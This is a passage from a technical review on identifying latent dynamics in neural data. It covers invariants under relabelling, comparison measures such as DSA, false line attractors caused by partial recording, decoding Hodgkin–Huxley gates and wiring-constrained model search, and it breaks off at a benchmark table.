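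A little random variation in the actions is enough in theory, but when the variation is small, a predictor with small errors on the training data can have large errors elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues considered a policy whose actions vary randomly around the values set by the state, with variance $\sigma^2$. They constructed a predictor whose squared error grows by a factor of $1/\sigma^2$ when the variance is 1 instead. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this predictor's squared error becomes 100 times larger, though other predictors may do better.

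Their simulations showed the same pattern for four curved observation functions. When the state fully determined the actions, the models made accurate predictions for the usual actions but failed on others, even though the encoder had recovered the state well. More varied actions improved the predictions and nearly eliminated the planning errors. Klindt and colleagues found that the policy can also affect recovery of the state. For a simulated robot arm, their method recovered the state when the training data covered the possible positions evenly. It did not when the data came from a policy that moved the arm towards goals, because the arm spent most of its time in a small part of the space.

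## Properties that every equivalent model shares

An *invariant* is a property that has the same value in every observationally equivalent model, so a researcher can report it without defending a choice of axes. Which properties are invariant depends on the transformations that connect the equivalent models. In the table, $d$ and $e$ are differences between latent states, $Q$ is the covariance of the shocks, and a fixed point $x^*$ is a state that the transition function $g$ leaves unchanged. Each property is also invariant under the more limited transformations in the rows above it.

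| Change of the latent state | What survives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection with a shift, $x' = Rx + c$ | Distances and angles | The shift cancels in differences, and $(Rd)^\top(Re) = d^\top e$ |
| Affine map, $x' = Mx + c$ | Straight lines and flat subspaces | $M(x+sv)+c = (Mx+c)+s\,Mv$, which is again a line |
| | Proportions along a line, such as midpoints | The number $s$ is the same on both sides of that equation |
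| | Eigenvalues of linear dynamics | The transition matrix becomes $MAM^{-1}$ |
| | Distance in units of the typical shock, $\sqrt{d^\top Q^{-1} d}$ | $d$ becomes $Md$ and $Q$ becomes $MQM^\top$, so $M$ cancels |
| Smooth invertible map, $x' = h(x)$ | Number of fixed points | If $g(x^*) = x^*$, the relabelled transition function leaves $h(x^*)$ in place |
| | Stability of fixed points | $h$ is continuous, so paths that approach $x^*$ become paths that approach $h(x^*)$ |
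| | Topology of attractors | $h$ can bend or stretch a ring but can't cut it into a line |
| | Eigenvalues of the linearised dynamics at a fixed point | $J' = HJH^{-1}$, derived below |

An attractor is a set of states that activity returns to after a disturbance. Its topology is the set of properties that bending and stretching don't change. A ring and a line have different topologies, because removing one point from the middle of a line splits it in two, while removing one from a ring leaves it in one piece.

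### Decay rates near a resting state

Close to a fixed point, a smooth transition function is almost linear: $g(x^*+d) \approx x^* + Jd$, where $J$ is its Jacobian at $x^*$. The eigenvalues of $J$ give the rates at which small pushes fade. A curved relabelling $h$ turns $g$ into $g' = h\circ g\circ h^{-1}$. If $H(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $h$ at $x$, the chain rule gives

$$J'(h(x)) = H(g(x))\,J(x)\,H(x)^{-1}.$$

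At a fixed point $g(x^*) = x^*$, so $H$ and $H^{-1}$ are both evaluated at $x^*$ and $J' = HJH^{-1}$. $J'$ therefore has the same eigenvalues as $J$, as with the transition matrix of a linear model, so all models related in this way have the same decay rates and cycle lengths near the fixed point.

Away from the resting state, the slopes of equivalent models can differ. If a second modeller records low mood as $x' = e^x$ instead of $x$, the rule $0.9x$ becomes $(x')^{0.9}$. The first rule has a slope of 0.9 everywhere, while the second has a slope of 0.9 at the resting state $x' = 1$, 0.67 at $x' = 20$ and 1.21 at $x' = 0.05$. Where the second slope is above 1, small differences between patients grow on the second modeller's scale but shrink on the first's.

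The inverse of $h$ must be smooth too. For example, raising the absolute value of $x$ to the power 6.58 and keeping the sign turns the rule $0.9x$ into $0.5x$. This map is continuous and invertible, so the two systems are topologically equivalent, even though a push takes about 9.5 steps to fade in one and about 1.4 in the other. Requiring a smooth inverse excludes this map because its inverse is infinitely steep at zero.

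In practice, researchers search for fixed points numerically. The usual procedure, which *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces to David Sussillo and Omri Barak, minimises

$$q(x) = \tfrac12\lVert g(x) - x\rVert^2 .$$

Many studies also accept slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero. If $q$ is exactly zero at a point, it is zero there in any coordinates, but a nonzero $q$ depends on the scale of the state. Measuring the state in units ten times smaller multiplies $q$ by 100, so a slow point may fall below a fixed threshold in one model and above it in an equivalent one.

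Random shocks can shift the resting state of an estimated rule. Suppose the shocks to $x$ have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the second modeller estimates the *average* next value of $x'$. The estimated rule is then $1.046\,(x')^{0.9}$, because the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 1.046, and its resting state is 1.57 instead of 1. A more strongly curved relabelling can even change the number of resting states in the averaged rule. This problem doesn't arise under affine maps, or in models whose constant Gaussian noise already rules out curved relabellings.

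### Measuring distance through the readout

Curved relabellings preserve no ordinary distance between latent states. Syrota and colleagues showed that a different distance survives, one that measures how much the expected observation changes on the way from one state to the other. Let $\gamma(t)$ be a path between two states as $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and let $f$ be the readout. The length of the path is

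$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Big\lVert \frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t)) \Big\rVert\,dt = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma^\top J_f^\top J_f\,\dot\gamma}\;dt ,$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the readout. The *geodesic distance* between the states is the length of the shortest such path. In an equivalent model the path is $h(\gamma)$ and the readout is $f\circ h^{-1}$. The relabelling cancels, because $f(h^{-1}(h(\gamma))) = f(\gamma)$. Each path produces the same observations in both models, so the shortest length is the same too.

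For example, suppose expected tiredness is $3x$, and three patients have low mood $x$ of 0, 1 and 2. On the second modeller's scale, their values are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second gap is almost three times as wide as the first. But the second modeller's readout is $3\ln x'$, so the geodesic distance across each gap is 3 in both models.

The distance between two states is measured along the surface of possible noiseless observations, not in a straight line. If a pair of expected ratings traces a semicircle of radius 1 between two states, the states are 3.14 apart, although the straight-line distance between their ratings is only 2.

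The theorem assumes that the latent states fill a closed, bounded region and that all candidate readouts produce the same set of noiseless observations. Each readout must be smooth and give different states different observations, and every small movement of the state must change the observation. Some generative models, such as normalizing flows, satisfy the condition on distinct observations by design, but ordinary variational autoencoders need not. Sequence models often violate this condition. In the photographed-cart example, two states that differ only in speed produce the same photograph, so the distance between them is zero.

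Angles and volumes measured through the readout are identifiable for the same reason. Ordinary straight-line distance is identifiable only if the surface of noiseless observations has no curvature, in which case the hidden states of equivalent models can differ only by rotations, reflections and shifts.

Syrota and colleagues tested the theorem by training 30 models from different random starting points and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. With images of three handwritten digits and a model that met all the assumptions, geodesic distances varied less than straight-line ones ($t = -8.64$). The difference was larger for photographs of faces ($t = -22.33$), even though that model, an autoencoder with 64 latent variables, did not guarantee that distinct states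 produce distinct observations. The published p-values are both 1.00 because the null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less. A test with the opposite null hypothesis would decisively reject it, although the 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and so are not independent.

The result depends on how one measures differences between observations. If a clinic records sleep in minutes instead of hours, differences in sleep count 60 times as much. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units and that an explicit choice is better than a hidden one. This is convincing for seven symptoms rated on one scale, but less so for a mixture of blood tests and questionnaires. Once the clinic has chosen a measure, it can assess whether an illness progresses at a steady pace, which it cannot do using straight-line distances in such a model. Pace here means the rate of change in expected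 symptoms, and the method still gives no meaning to any axis.

### What comparison measures ignore

Researchers often compare the latent states of two models, or of a model and a brain. Each similarity measure ignores certain differences, so choosing a measure means deciding which differences count as relabelling.

Procrustes alignment starts from two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, that hold the two systems' states at the same times for the same inputs. It centres the matrices, often rescales them to the same overall size, and finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises $\lVert X - RY\rVert_F$, the root of the summed squared differences. The minimum value is the distance between the two sets of states, which can be large for a stretched copy of the same model, as in the linear simulation.

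Canonical correlation analysis also ignores stretching and shearing. It takes a weighted sum of each system's coordinates, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search for pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones and averages the correlations. A direction with almost no activity counts as much as a dominant one, so many researchers first discard the weakest directions, keeping about 95% of the variance. This version is called SVCCA.

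*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where SVCCA scores were misleading. When trained and untrained recurrent networks received the same inputs, an untrained network could correlate more strongly with a trained one than two trained networks with different activation functions did with each other. The scores reflected the networks' design more than what they had learned.

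Neither measure accounts for dynamics, so shuffling the time steps of both recordings in the same way leaves both scores unchanged. In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) simulated three decision circuits: one with two resting states, one with a line attractor and one with a single resting state. They chose inputs that made the average trajectories indistinguishable, and Procrustes alignment did not distinguish the circuits.

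Their alternative, dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), compares rules of motion:

1. Combine each observation with several earlier ones into one long vector.
2. Compress these vectors to $r$ coordinates of equal variance.
3. Fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next compressed vector from the current one.
4. Compare the two systems' matrices after the best rotation or reflection $C$:

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C^\top C = I}\lVert A_1 - CA_2C^{-1}\rVert_F .$$

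A matrix can describe nonlinear dynamics if the vector includes enough functions of the state. Suppose $u_{t+1} = 0.9u_t$ and $v_{t+1} = 0.5v_t + u_t^2$. The square makes the second rule nonlinear, but adding $w = u^2$ as a third coordinate gives $w_{t+1} = 0.81w_t$ and $v_{t+1} = 0.5v_t + w_t$, so all three rules are linear. Earlier observations supply such functions without anyone having to choose them.

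DSA separated the three decision circuits almost perfectly by using the noise in individual trials, which shows how a circuit responds to small disturbances. Ostrow and colleagues then deformed a simulated ring attractor, a model of the brain's sense of direction, and the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. When they cut the ring into a line and gradually closed it again, the distance from the open line stayed near zero until the ring was almost complete, then jumped to nearly $\pi/2$.

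Later tests were less clear-cut. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compared measures on noisy simulations of Lorenz attractors, a standard chaotic system. A good measure of the underlying dynamics should change little as the noise is reduced in steps. DSA changed by 0.017, Procrustes by 0.039 and centred kernel alignment, another measure of geometry, by 0.045. The distance should also fall in a straight line as a second attractor is gradually removed from a mixture, and the straight-line fits were 0.99, 0.97 and 0.96 respectively. Guilhot and colleagues call DSA's advantage on these tests "very slight" and note that its values stayed furthest from zero. DSA did better on trained networks. Networks that had practised more parts of a compound task should have dynamics closer to those of networks trained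 on the whole task, and only DSA gave the expected order.

In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) identified a deeper problem, which is that DSA can fail to match systems that are *topologically conjugate*, even though it is meant to recognise them. Two systems are topologically conjugate if a continuous relabelling with a continuous inverse turns one into the other. DSA's last step searches only over rotations and reflections of the fitted matrices. Because the compressed coordinates have equal variance, this is enough to undo an invertible linear change of the data, apart from any directions lost in compression. But a nonlinear relabelling can change which functions of the data the compression keeps, and then no rotation makes the matrices match.

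Godara and colleagues took a system in which a number's distance from one half shrinks to either 50% or 80% of its previous value at each step, and compared it with a relabelled copy. As the relabelling became wavier, the DSA distance rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the dynamics were the same. Ostrow and colleagues' ring test therefore shows only that DSA is robust to one family of deformations.

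DSA can also make the opposite error and miss a real difference between two systems. For example, one rule shifts an endless sequence of coin tosses one place to the left, and another does the same to rolls of a three-sided die. The first leaves two sequences unchanged, all heads and all tails, while the second leaves three unchanged, so no relabelling of the sequences turns one rule into the other. Yet the infinite matrices that describe the two rules are equal after a suitable rotation, so even a perfect version of DSA would score the systems as identical.

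Godara and colleagues propose a measure that accepts only alignments produced by an actual relabelling of states. In the wavy test its distance never exceeded about 0.08, but they had supplied a family of relabellings that contained the right one, and a researcher with brain recordings would not have such a family. According to *InputDSA*, DSA may also classify two similar systems as different because different inputs drive them.

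### Do networks trained on the same task share their dynamics?

Separately trained networks are rarely exact relabellings of each other, but they may still share some invariants. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size and strength of regularisation. In one task, the network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to report the last pulse on each. The typical network stored the eight possible combinations as stable fixed points at the corners of a distorted cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the activity from one corner to another.

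The networks were compared by starting each one slightly away from every fixed point, 100 times, and mapping the routes it took between fixed points. The maps were very similar across architectures, while SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. The comparison left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was, but these were under 10% of the total.

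In a task that requires adding up one of two noisy signals, all the architectures approximated a line attractor, but their eigenvalues differed. The simplest networks stored the sum in one pattern with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks had many such eigenvalues. Smooth relabelling preserves eigenvalues at fixed points, so the simplest networks can't be relabelled copies of the gated ones.

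Newer experiments have found that networks trained on the same task can reach dynamically different solutions, although *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* still presents convergence to equivalent solutions as a general result. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found several types of solution to each task it studied, and some of the differences appeared only when the networks had to extrapolate. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), networks that learned to keep track of a direction while turning had fixed points that varied widely in number and arrangement. Networks that were equally accurate over the trained duration could behave very differently later. With many fixed points, the remembered direction drifts only as far as the next one, whereas with a limit cycle, in which activity keeps circulating, the error can eventually reach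 180 degrees.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether the tasks themselves require the usual structure. All 40 of their conventionally trained networks learned line attractors to add up a signal. They then trained further networks with a penalty that applied when a conventional network's activity could be linearly predicted from theirs. These networks solved the same task with oscillations instead of a line attractor, and networks trained this way on the three-channel memory task stored the pulses without stable fixed points. The common solution therefore reflects a bias of standard training, and a brain that learns differently might not share it. Qian and Pehlevan cite work by Marino Pagan and colleagues in which a large population of networks trained on one decision task covered only a small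 part of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings.

Training conditions affect how much trained networks agree. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compared 3,400 networks and found that larger size, and penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, made their dynamics more alike. This finding is subject to the weaknesses of DSA, the method used to measure similarity. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) again found several internal structures for one task and one training objective, and recommends repeating the training to separate robust features from those that arise by chance in a single run.

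### Agreement on a false answer

The table applies only when an invertible map connects the equivalent models. An unused latent variable breaks this condition, as it does in linear models. If the unused variable has two stable resting states of its own, it at least doubles the number of such states in the whole model without changing any prediction. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, a set of simulated benchmarks for models of brain activity, warns that comparing predicted with observed activity probably misses features like these that the real system lacks.

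A property shared by every equivalent model can also be false of the system being modeled, because the model class is wrong. A linear model $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + b$ in which every deviation from rest dies out has exactly one fixed point, $(I-A)^{-1}b$. If a patient has two resting conditions, one well and one ill, every equivalent linear model still has only one fixed point, and they all share a decay time that may be wrong. Refitting the model from a hundred random starting points would give the same false result each time.

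## Models that predict well and have the wrong dynamics

Decay rates, fixed points and attractors don't depend on the choice of axes, but a fitted model can still get them wrong. To find out when this happens, researchers simulate a system whose rules they know, fit a model to the simulated recordings and compare the model's dynamics with the true ones. Several such studies found models that reproduced the recordings closely but had the wrong dynamics. The causes included unrecorded neurons, variables that change too fast for the model, too little variety in the stimuli, and unmeasured inputs.

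### Two circuits, one diagnosis

An integrator is a circuit that keeps a running total of its input, such as the evidence so far that a target is on the left. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two integrators of 500 neurons each. Both obey

$$\tau\dot z = -z + Jz + bu ,$$

where $z$ is the activity of the neurons, $u$ is the input, $J$ contains the connection strengths and $\tau$ is the time constant of a single neuron. A pattern of activity with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J$ fades with the time constant $\tau/(1-\lambda)$. In this continuous-time notation, an eigenvalue of 0 means that the pattern fades as fast as a single unconnected neuron, and an eigenvalue of 1 means that it never fades.

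The first circuit is an approximate line attractor. One eigenvalue is 0.999 and the others are 0.2, so one pattern lasts for $1000\tau$ and stores the total, while all others fade within about $\tau$. The connections must be precise, because the memory shrinks to $100\tau$ if the top eigenvalue falls to 0.99.

The second circuit is a feedforward chain that passes activity through a long series of stages, each of which fades within about $\tau$. All the eigenvalues are 0, so no pattern sustains itself, but a signal can take up to about $500\tau$ to cross the chain, and the combined activity of the stages approximates the running total. Small errors in the connections do much less harm here. Each stage is a pattern spread over all the neurons, so the sequence is not obvious in a recording.

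Qian and colleagues recorded 25 neurons from each circuit, or 5%, and fitted a linear model with five latent variables. They also gave the fitting program the true input. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. To classify the dynamics, Qian and colleagues used the *line attractor score*,

$$\log_2\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2},$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two longest time constants in the fitted model. Aditya Nair and colleagues introduced this score in a study that reported a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus, and they counted values above 1 as approximate line attractors. A score of 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts twice as long as the next. The true score of the chain is 0, because all its eigenvalues are equal. Both fitted models scored above 6, which means that the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next.

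The small size of the fitted model explains the mistake. Five latent variables can form a chain of at most five stages, which holds a signal for only a few $\tau$, so a model this small can produce slow activity only with an eigenvalue close to 1. Recording more neurons doesn't help if the modeller then compresses their activity into a few latent variables. Many researchers choose the smallest number of latent variables that explains most of the variance. For these two circuits that rule would select at most two, so preferring simple models in this way favours line attractors.

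### When amplification looks like memory

To calculate the error exactly, Qian and colleagues replaced the input with white noise, which has no memory of its own, and gave every neuron independent noise of equal strength. They call this an optimistic assumption, because the noise pushes the activity in all directions and so reveals more of the dynamics than a single input would. The fitted model now has one variable for each recorded neuron. Let $B$ be the true connection matrix, $S$ the covariance of all the neurons once their activity has settled, $P$ the matrix that selects the recorded neurons, and $\rho$ the strength of the shrinkage. With an unlimited recording, the estimated connection matrix is

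$$\hat A = PBSP^\top\,(PSP^\top + \rho I)^{-1}.$$

This is a regression formula. The first part, $PBSP^\top$, is the covariance between the signals the recorded neurons receive from the whole network and their own activity. The second part divides by the covariance of that activity. If every neuron is recorded and $\rho$ tends to zero, $S$ cancels and $\hat A = B$.

The smallest case that goes wrong has two neurons. A hidden neuron drives the recorded one with weight $w$, and there are no other connections:

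$$B = \begin{pmatrix}0&w\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix}1+\tfrac{w^2}{2}&\tfrac{w}{2}\\[2pt] \tfrac{w}{2}&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The units are such that a neuron with no incoming connections has variance 1. Both eigenvalues of $B$ are 0. With $\rho = 0$, the formula gives

$$\hat A = \frac{w\cdot w/2}{1+w^2/2} = \frac{w^2}{2+w^2}.$$

For $w = 4$ this is $16/18 = 8/9$, and the apparent time constant is $\tau/(1-8/9) = 9\tau$. The recorded neuron doesn't excite itself, but it tends to be active when the hidden neuron is, because it has been receiving that neuron's signal. The hidden neuron's input therefore appears in the regression as self-excitation of the recorded neuron.

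The apparent time constant, in units of $\tau$, always equals the variance of the recorded neuron, which here is $1 + 16/2 = 9$. A model with a single variable and noise of fixed strength can produce a large variance only if the variable decays slowly, which lets the noise accumulate. In the real circuit, the variance is large because the hidden neuron's signal is amplified as it enters the recorded neuron.

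A researcher could catch this particular error by looking at longer delays. At a delay of $3\tau$, the true correlation between the neuron's activity and its earlier value is 0.18, but the fitted model predicts 0.72. Larger fitted models have more freedom to match the data, and the five-variable models of the two integrators showed no such sign of error.

Longer chains make the error worse. If only the last neuron of a 500-neuron chain with connections of strength 1 is recorded, the same formula gives an apparent time constant of about $25\tau$, which grows with the square root of the chain's length. Qian and colleagues also showed that, for any fixed number of recorded neurons at the end of the chain, the fitted model approaches a simple limit as the unrecorded part gets longer. The limit is a short chain whose first neuron never decays. It is a line attractor, with one eigenvalue of 1 and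 the rest 0.

### Why symmetric networks are safe

The error cannot occur in a symmetric network, where any two neurons influence each other equally strongly. In such a network $S = (I-B)^{-1}$, so $BS = S - I$, and for $\rho = 0$ the estimate becomes

$$\hat A = I - (PSP^\top)^{-1}.$$

The fitted time constants, in units of $\tau$, are therefore the eigenvalues of $PSP^\top$, while the true ones are the eigenvalues of $S$. Since $PSP^\top$ is a block of the symmetric matrix $S$, its eigenvalues lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $S$, so no fitted time constant can be longer than the longest one in the circuit. For example, two neurons that excite each other with weight 0.8 have a slowest time constant of $5\tau$, but a model fitted to one of them gives $2.8\tau$.

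Qian and colleagues proved the same limit for all *normal* networks, those with $BB^\top = B^\top B$, in which activity patterns are at right angles and don't feed into each other. The chain is not normal, because each of its patterns drives the next. Brain circuits are unlikely to be normal either, since a neuron often excites cells that inhibit it.

A real line attractor remains visible in a small sample, although it looks weaker. Suppose a symmetric network has eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.2, and the recorded 5% of neurons carry 5% of the slow pattern. The formula then gives a slowest time constant of about $51\tau$ instead of $1000\tau$, and a line attractor score of 5.4 instead of 9.6. Scores far above 1 are therefore expected from both a line attractor and a long chain, so such a score is weak evidence for choosing between them.

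Models fitted to low-rank networks, like those fitted to chains, can have the wrong dynamics. Many theorists model the cortex with these networks, whose connection matrices have only a few independent components. Qian and colleagues built low-rank networks in which all the eigenvalues were 0 but noise along a few directions was strongly amplified. Models fitted to 5% of the neurons showed a line attractor when the network had rank two and a plane of almost stationary states when it had rank three.

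### False rhythms in nonlinear networks

In a linear model, an eigenvalue above 1 makes activity grow without limit. That would contradict any stable recording, so a linear fit overestimates eigenvalues only up to 1. Nonlinear networks don't have this limit. When Qian and colleagues passed each neuron's activity through a $\tanh$ function, the fitted models could have eigenvalues above 1 because the $\tanh$ kept activity within bounds. The resting state then became unstable, and activity moved away from it. Some fitted models developed limit cycles and others had extra stable fixed points, neither of which existed in the simulated circuits.

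Qian and colleagues tried four common fitting methods on recordings of 5% or 10% of the neurons, and all four produced the wrong attractors. Adding 200 hidden units to stand in for the unrecorded neurons didn't solve the problem, and no relabelling of the hidden states can remove the false attractors.

### The right states with the wrong rates of change

Apart from errors caused by unrecorded neurons, a model can represent a system's hidden variables accurately and still be wrong about how fast they change. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) demonstrated this in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, using one of the best-understood systems in neuroscience.

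In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The voltage $V$ across the membrane depends on currents of sodium and potassium ions, and these currents depend on three hidden variables called gates: $n$ for potassium, $m$ and $h$ for sodium. Each gate has a value between 0 and 1 and moves towards an equilibrium that depends on the voltage:

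$$\tau_x(V)\,\dot x = x_\infty(V) - x ,$$

where $x$ stands for any of the three gates, $x_\infty$ is its equilibrium and $\tau_x$ is its time constant.

The $m$ gate is the fast one, with a time constant of at most 0.5 milliseconds in these simulations. Hodgkin and Huxley couldn't observe the gates, so they inferred them largely from the *voltage clamp*, in which the experimenter holds the voltage at chosen values and measures the current needed to do so. In a *current clamp*, the experimenter injects a chosen current and measures the voltage.

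Zang and colleagues asked whether machine learning could repeat the discovery. They simulated 2,600 recordings with both kinds of clamp and trained models on current and voltage alone. The main model had between one and six latent variables, each relaxing towards a voltage-dependent equilibrium, and computed the current as a sum of conductance-like terms. This structure builds in a good deal of physics, but Zang and colleagues kept all gate information out of training and model selection, including the number of gates, their values, their time constants and the formulas that connect them to the currents. They then applied four successive tests.

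The first test was to predict 20 milliseconds of the response from the preceding 15. Averaged across the two clamps, the error was 0.63 of the response's standard deviation with one latent variable and 0.45 with three. Five three-variable models trained from different random starting points had almost the same errors. It looks as if the models rediscovered the three gates, although adding more variables reduced the error further. Prediction was much better under voltage clamp, where the error with three variables was 0.15, than under current clamp. The neuron fires under current clamp, and even the six-variable models predicted the exact number of spikes in only about half of the test windows.

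In the second test, Zang and colleagues fitted a decoder to see whether the gates $n$, $m$ and $h$ could be calculated from the latent variables and the voltage. On new recordings with types of stimulation used in training, the three-variable models reached an average $R^2$ of 0.995, where 1 means perfect decoding and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The third test applied the same decoder to types of stimulation that were not in the training data. $R^2$ was 0.38 for the three-variable models and 0.84 for the six-variable models.

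The fourth test examined the dynamics. If the latent state is a smooth relabelling of the gates, the decoder should translate not only positions but also movements. For a decoder $r(z, V)$, the chain rule gives the implied rate of change of the gates:

$$\dot{\hat x} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial z}\,\dot z + \frac{\partial r}{\partial V}\,\dot V .$$

Zang and colleagues compared this rate with the one in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. They used the same 39,616 voltage-clamp points for the states and the rates, and left out the moments at which the voltage jumps. The results for the $m$ gate, averaged over five training runs, were:

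| Latent variables | $m$ decoded from voltage alone | $m$ decoded from voltage and latent state | Rate of change of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

Because $m$ is so fast, it is almost always close to its equilibrium, and a decoder given only the voltage already scores 0.976 (first column). Adding the latent state removes 67% to 77% of the remaining squared error. But reporting only the score above 0.99 (second column) would credit the model with much that can be decoded from the voltage alone. The same problem was worse under current clamp. With three latent variables, the decoder scored 0.89 when it received the measured voltage and 0.41 when it received the model's predicted voltage.

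### Why accurate states can have inaccurate rates

Let $e_x = \hat x - x$ be the error in a decoded gate and $f_x$ the Hodgkin–Huxley rate. Adding and subtracting the correct rate at the decoded state splits the error in the rate into two parts:

$$\dot{\hat x} - f_x(x,V) = \underbrace{\dot{\hat x} - f_x(\hat x,V)}_{\text{wrong rate for the decoded state}} \;\underbrace{-\;\frac{e_x}{\tau_x(V)}}_{\text{amplified state error}} .$$

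The second part shows why fast variables are difficult. Suppose the decoder gives 0.51 for a gate whose true value is 0.50. The resulting error in the rate is 0.002 per millisecond if the gate's time constant is 5 milliseconds, but 0.2 per millisecond if it is 0.05 milliseconds. The slower gates did have better rates in the three-variable models, with scores of 0.90 for $n$ and 0.74 for $h$. The two parts can also cancel or reinforce each other, so models with almost identical state scores can have very different rate errors.

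Amplification is only part of the explanation. Zang and colleagues also started from the decoded gates and compared the model's next step with the step that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations take from the same point, so an error in the starting state can't affect the comparison. The three-variable models still scored only 0.14 for the $m$ gate, where assuming no change scores about zero. Zang and colleagues also summarised the learned movement of $m$ by a single relaxation time, which was several times too long.

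These failures don't seem to require a model with special structure. S4D, a general-purpose sequence model with a diagonal transition matrix, was the strongest predictor in the study and showed the same problem. It decoded $m$ with a score of 0.993, but its rate of change scored only 0.41. On unfamiliar types of stimulation, the rate score fell to 0.20, although the decoded states still scored 0.97.

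The decoder could also be causing the error in the rates, since it was fitted to the values of the gates and not to their rates. To test the procedure, Zang and colleagues replaced the model's latent state with the true gates, mixed by a known invertible map. The rate score for $m$ was then 0.995 with an affine map and 0.970 with a nonlinear one, so the procedure can detect correct dynamics for this gate. It is less reliable for $n$, which scored only 0.75 with the nonlinear map. Zang and colleagues also fitted some decoders partly to the rates. Giving the rates more weight reduced their error but made the decoded states worse, and no setting made both accurate.

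Whether a model can handle interventions also depends on what it receives during training. Zang and colleagues compared two versions of a method that searches for short equations in the latent variables. Only one version received the experimenter's command (the injected current or imposed voltage). Under new stimulation, the gates could be decoded equally well from both versions, with scores of about 0.74. But under voltage clamp, the velocity score was 0.63 with the command and −0.12 without it, worse than guessing the average.

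These results come from one simulated cell type with fixed parameters, and someone may yet improve the models and decoders. Even so, they undermine the common argument in research on neural networks and brains that a model has found the mechanism because a simple decoder can read the true variables from its hidden state.

### A simulated fish and its wiring diagram

If neither prediction nor decoding is enough, a modeller needs more information. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested one source, a map of which neurons connect to which. They used a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving patterns, as real larvae do to hold their position in a current. They modelled a part of its circuit that has 36 units in three layers. An early visual layer drives a later visual layer, which combines signals from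 the two eyes and drives the command neurons for swimming and turning.

A large language model wrote candidate models as program code, and a search procedure repeatedly selected promising candidates for the language model to revise. The search judged candidates only by how well they predicted activity on validation data. Lueckmann and colleagues took the training data from three patterns of visual motion and kept a fourth for a final test.

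The best model from this search had almost ten times less error than established forecasting methods on the familiar patterns, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the fourth. To see why, Lueckmann and colleagues calculated how a small change in each unit affects every other unit one step later. In the real circuit, units in the later visual layer depend on the early layer and don't influence each other. The model largely missed the connections between the layers and included false ones within the later layer. It used the later layer's past activity as a substitute for visual input, which works as long as the stimuli are familiar.

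Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a description of the circuit's structure, including which connections exist but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best model from this search predicted the fourth pattern much better. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and their relative strengths. Its error was more than 30 times smaller than the unconstrained model's for the connections and more than 5 times smaller for the response to a sudden disturbance. The top 50 models from each search showed the same difference.

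This success is partly due to the description, which ruled out connections within the later visual layer and so prevented the constrained search from making the unconstrained model's main mistake. The more informative result is that the search recovered the signs and strengths of the connections. This suggests that a wiring diagram can be enough to recover them without any measurement of synaptic strength, at least when every unit is recorded without noise.

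Lueckmann and colleagues also tested the circuit's true equations without the visual input. Activity in the equations then died away, while the input sustained it in the simulated fish, so the true equations predicted worse than a naive forecast that activity would stay at its recent average. Anyone who ranked models by prediction error and had no record of the input would have rejected the correct equations.

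### Measuring more than reconstruction

Different groups test their methods on different simulations, which makes the results hard to compare. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) proposed a common set of tests in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. They train a network on a task, such as the three-channel memory task or the control of a simulated arm, and generate artificial spikes from its hidden activity. Other researchers can then fit their models to these spikes and compare the results with the original network.

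Versteeg and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can fail. It *underfits* when it misses features of the activity. It *invents features* when its latent state contains activity that the true system lacks. If it must also infer the inputs, it can show *dynamical misattribution*, attributing to the inputs what the system generates by itself, or the reverse.

The symptom diary gives a simple example of misattribution. Suppose low mood follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ stands for the day's events. The model $x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t$ produces exactly the same moods if its events are $v_t = u_t - 0.1x_t$. In the first model, mood recovers by itself, while in the second it recovers only because helpful events arrive whenever the patient is low. If nobody recorded the events, choosing between the models requires an assumption about them, such as that they don't depend on mood.

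The benchmark has a measure for each kind of failure:

| Measure | What it compares | Failure it detects | Needs the true system |
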